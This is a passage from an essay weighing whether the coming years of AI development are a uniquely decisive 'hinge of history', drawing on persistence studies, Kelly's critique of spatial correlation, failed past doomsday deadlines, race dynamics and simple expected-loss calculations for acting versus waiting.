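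Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth looked back even further in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012). German towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 were more likely to have violence against Jews in the 1920s and voted more heavily for the Nazi Party. The link was weaker in cities with more trade or immigration, so even a 600-year-old pattern could change.

Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) casts doubt on much of this research. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in many ways, which is called spatial correlation, so two unrelated maps can appear to match. For example, 200 districts that fall into 20 groups of near-identical neighbours provide roughly as much evidence as 20 independent districts. Treating them as 200 makes a result look about three times as strong as it is. A result that appears to be 4 standard errors from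 zero, which would be very convincing, should be about 1.3, which could easily be chance.

Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals and replaced each one's historical explanation with noise, random numbers that are similar in neighbouring places. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern data better than the history did. This removes much of the statistical evidence that the past had an effect, though it doesn't show that there was none. Dell's comparison across a boundary is less exposed to this problem than a comparison of whole continents, but nearby districts can still share other characteristics.

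Even sound results come from a selected group of events. If 1,000 reforms each have a 1% chance of leaving a visible trace after 400 years, about ten will do so, and scholars will write books about them. Someone who reads only those books will think that reforms usually last for centuries, although about 99% left no visible trace. To estimate how often early choices persist, researchers would have to start with a list of choices from the time and follow all of them.

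These cases also provide little support for deliberate attempts to shape the future. The officials who imposed the *mita* wanted silver, and they could not have known how it would affect children's height four centuries later. A company's first powerful model could similarly have a lasting side effect that nobody there considered. The case for haste requires the company to be able to predict its lasting influence and know that it will be good.

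### Earlier last chances

People have often believed that their own moment was unique. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who urged the king of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer his neighbours before they could unite against him, calling the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king completed the conquest in 221 BC, but his dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. The opportunity was real, although it mostly benefited people other than those who seized it. Later dynasties kept much of the imperial system, and China had emperors until 1912.

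Some modern predictions of disaster have included deadlines. The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that it was certain some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years unless countries limited them. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Neither prediction came true.

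Failed warnings are a reason for caution about the next one, but they cannot show whether it is right. Nobody would survive to record a correct warning of human extinction, so every such warning on record is either wrong or still undecided. Some warnings also help people avoid the disaster. Snow may have been wrong because the danger was small, because governments responded to it, or because the world was lucky in 1962. Learning how reliable these warnings are would require comparing cases with similar evidence, and very few earlier technologies have helped to design their own successors.

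### How the number of windows affects the choice

Someone who believes there is a single decisive window has a reason to use all their resources before it closes. If there will be several windows, it is better to keep some resources in reserve, especially if people will understand the later ones better. Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of making the right irreversible choice now and would have an 80% chance in ten years. It should wait if it is certain to get another equally important opportunity then. If the probability of that opportunity is *k*, waiting is better only when 0.8*k* > 0.6, which means *k* is above 75%.

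MacAskill's estimate supports keeping options open, because it leaves about two thirds of the variance for later centuries. The November forecasts make action more urgent, but not necessarily deployment. Lifland and colleagues conclude that companies should pause or slow down a great deal, because the companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and China could probably steal the method for training one. People who accept the same dates but are more confident about alignment might conclude that their own country should hurry.

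Mowshowitz recommends plans that would work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. Strengthening security now, for example, would help a developer on either timetable. But a developer that published a dangerous model's weights because it thought 2027 was its last chance to influence the world could not easily recover.

False beliefs about timing can be dangerous because rivals act on them. Suppose AI powerful enough to fix the outcome will not be possible until 2035, but two governments both believe that whoever leads in 2027 will win. Each hurries because it expects the other to hurry, and both skip safety work they had eight more years to finish. An observer would see the race that forecasters had predicted for 2027 and might take it as proof that the year was decisive.

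The same belief can also justify harsh policies at home. In *are we living at hinge of history* (2020), Luke Kemp warns that states have long answered perceived threats with draconian measures, and that greater threats lead to more severe emergency powers. He mentions that some researchers have argued that preventing catastrophic technologies may require constant surveillance of every person on Earth. A government that built such a system to get through a decade it believed was dangerous would have created one of the tools for permanent control, even if the decade turned out to be ordinary.

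How confident someone needs to be that the coming years are decisive depends on what they plan to do. Let *w* be the probability that these years are decisive, *M* the loss from doing nothing if they are, and *H* the loss from acting if they are not. Acting is worthwhile when *wM* is greater than (1 − *w*)*H*. For preparing a way for inspectors to verify a slowdown, *H* might be a hundredth of *M*, so a 1% chance is enough to justify it. If deploying a poorly understood system could do as much lasting damage as doing nothing in decisive years, *w* has to be above one half, even on the generous assumption that deployment would work perfectly if the years were decisive.
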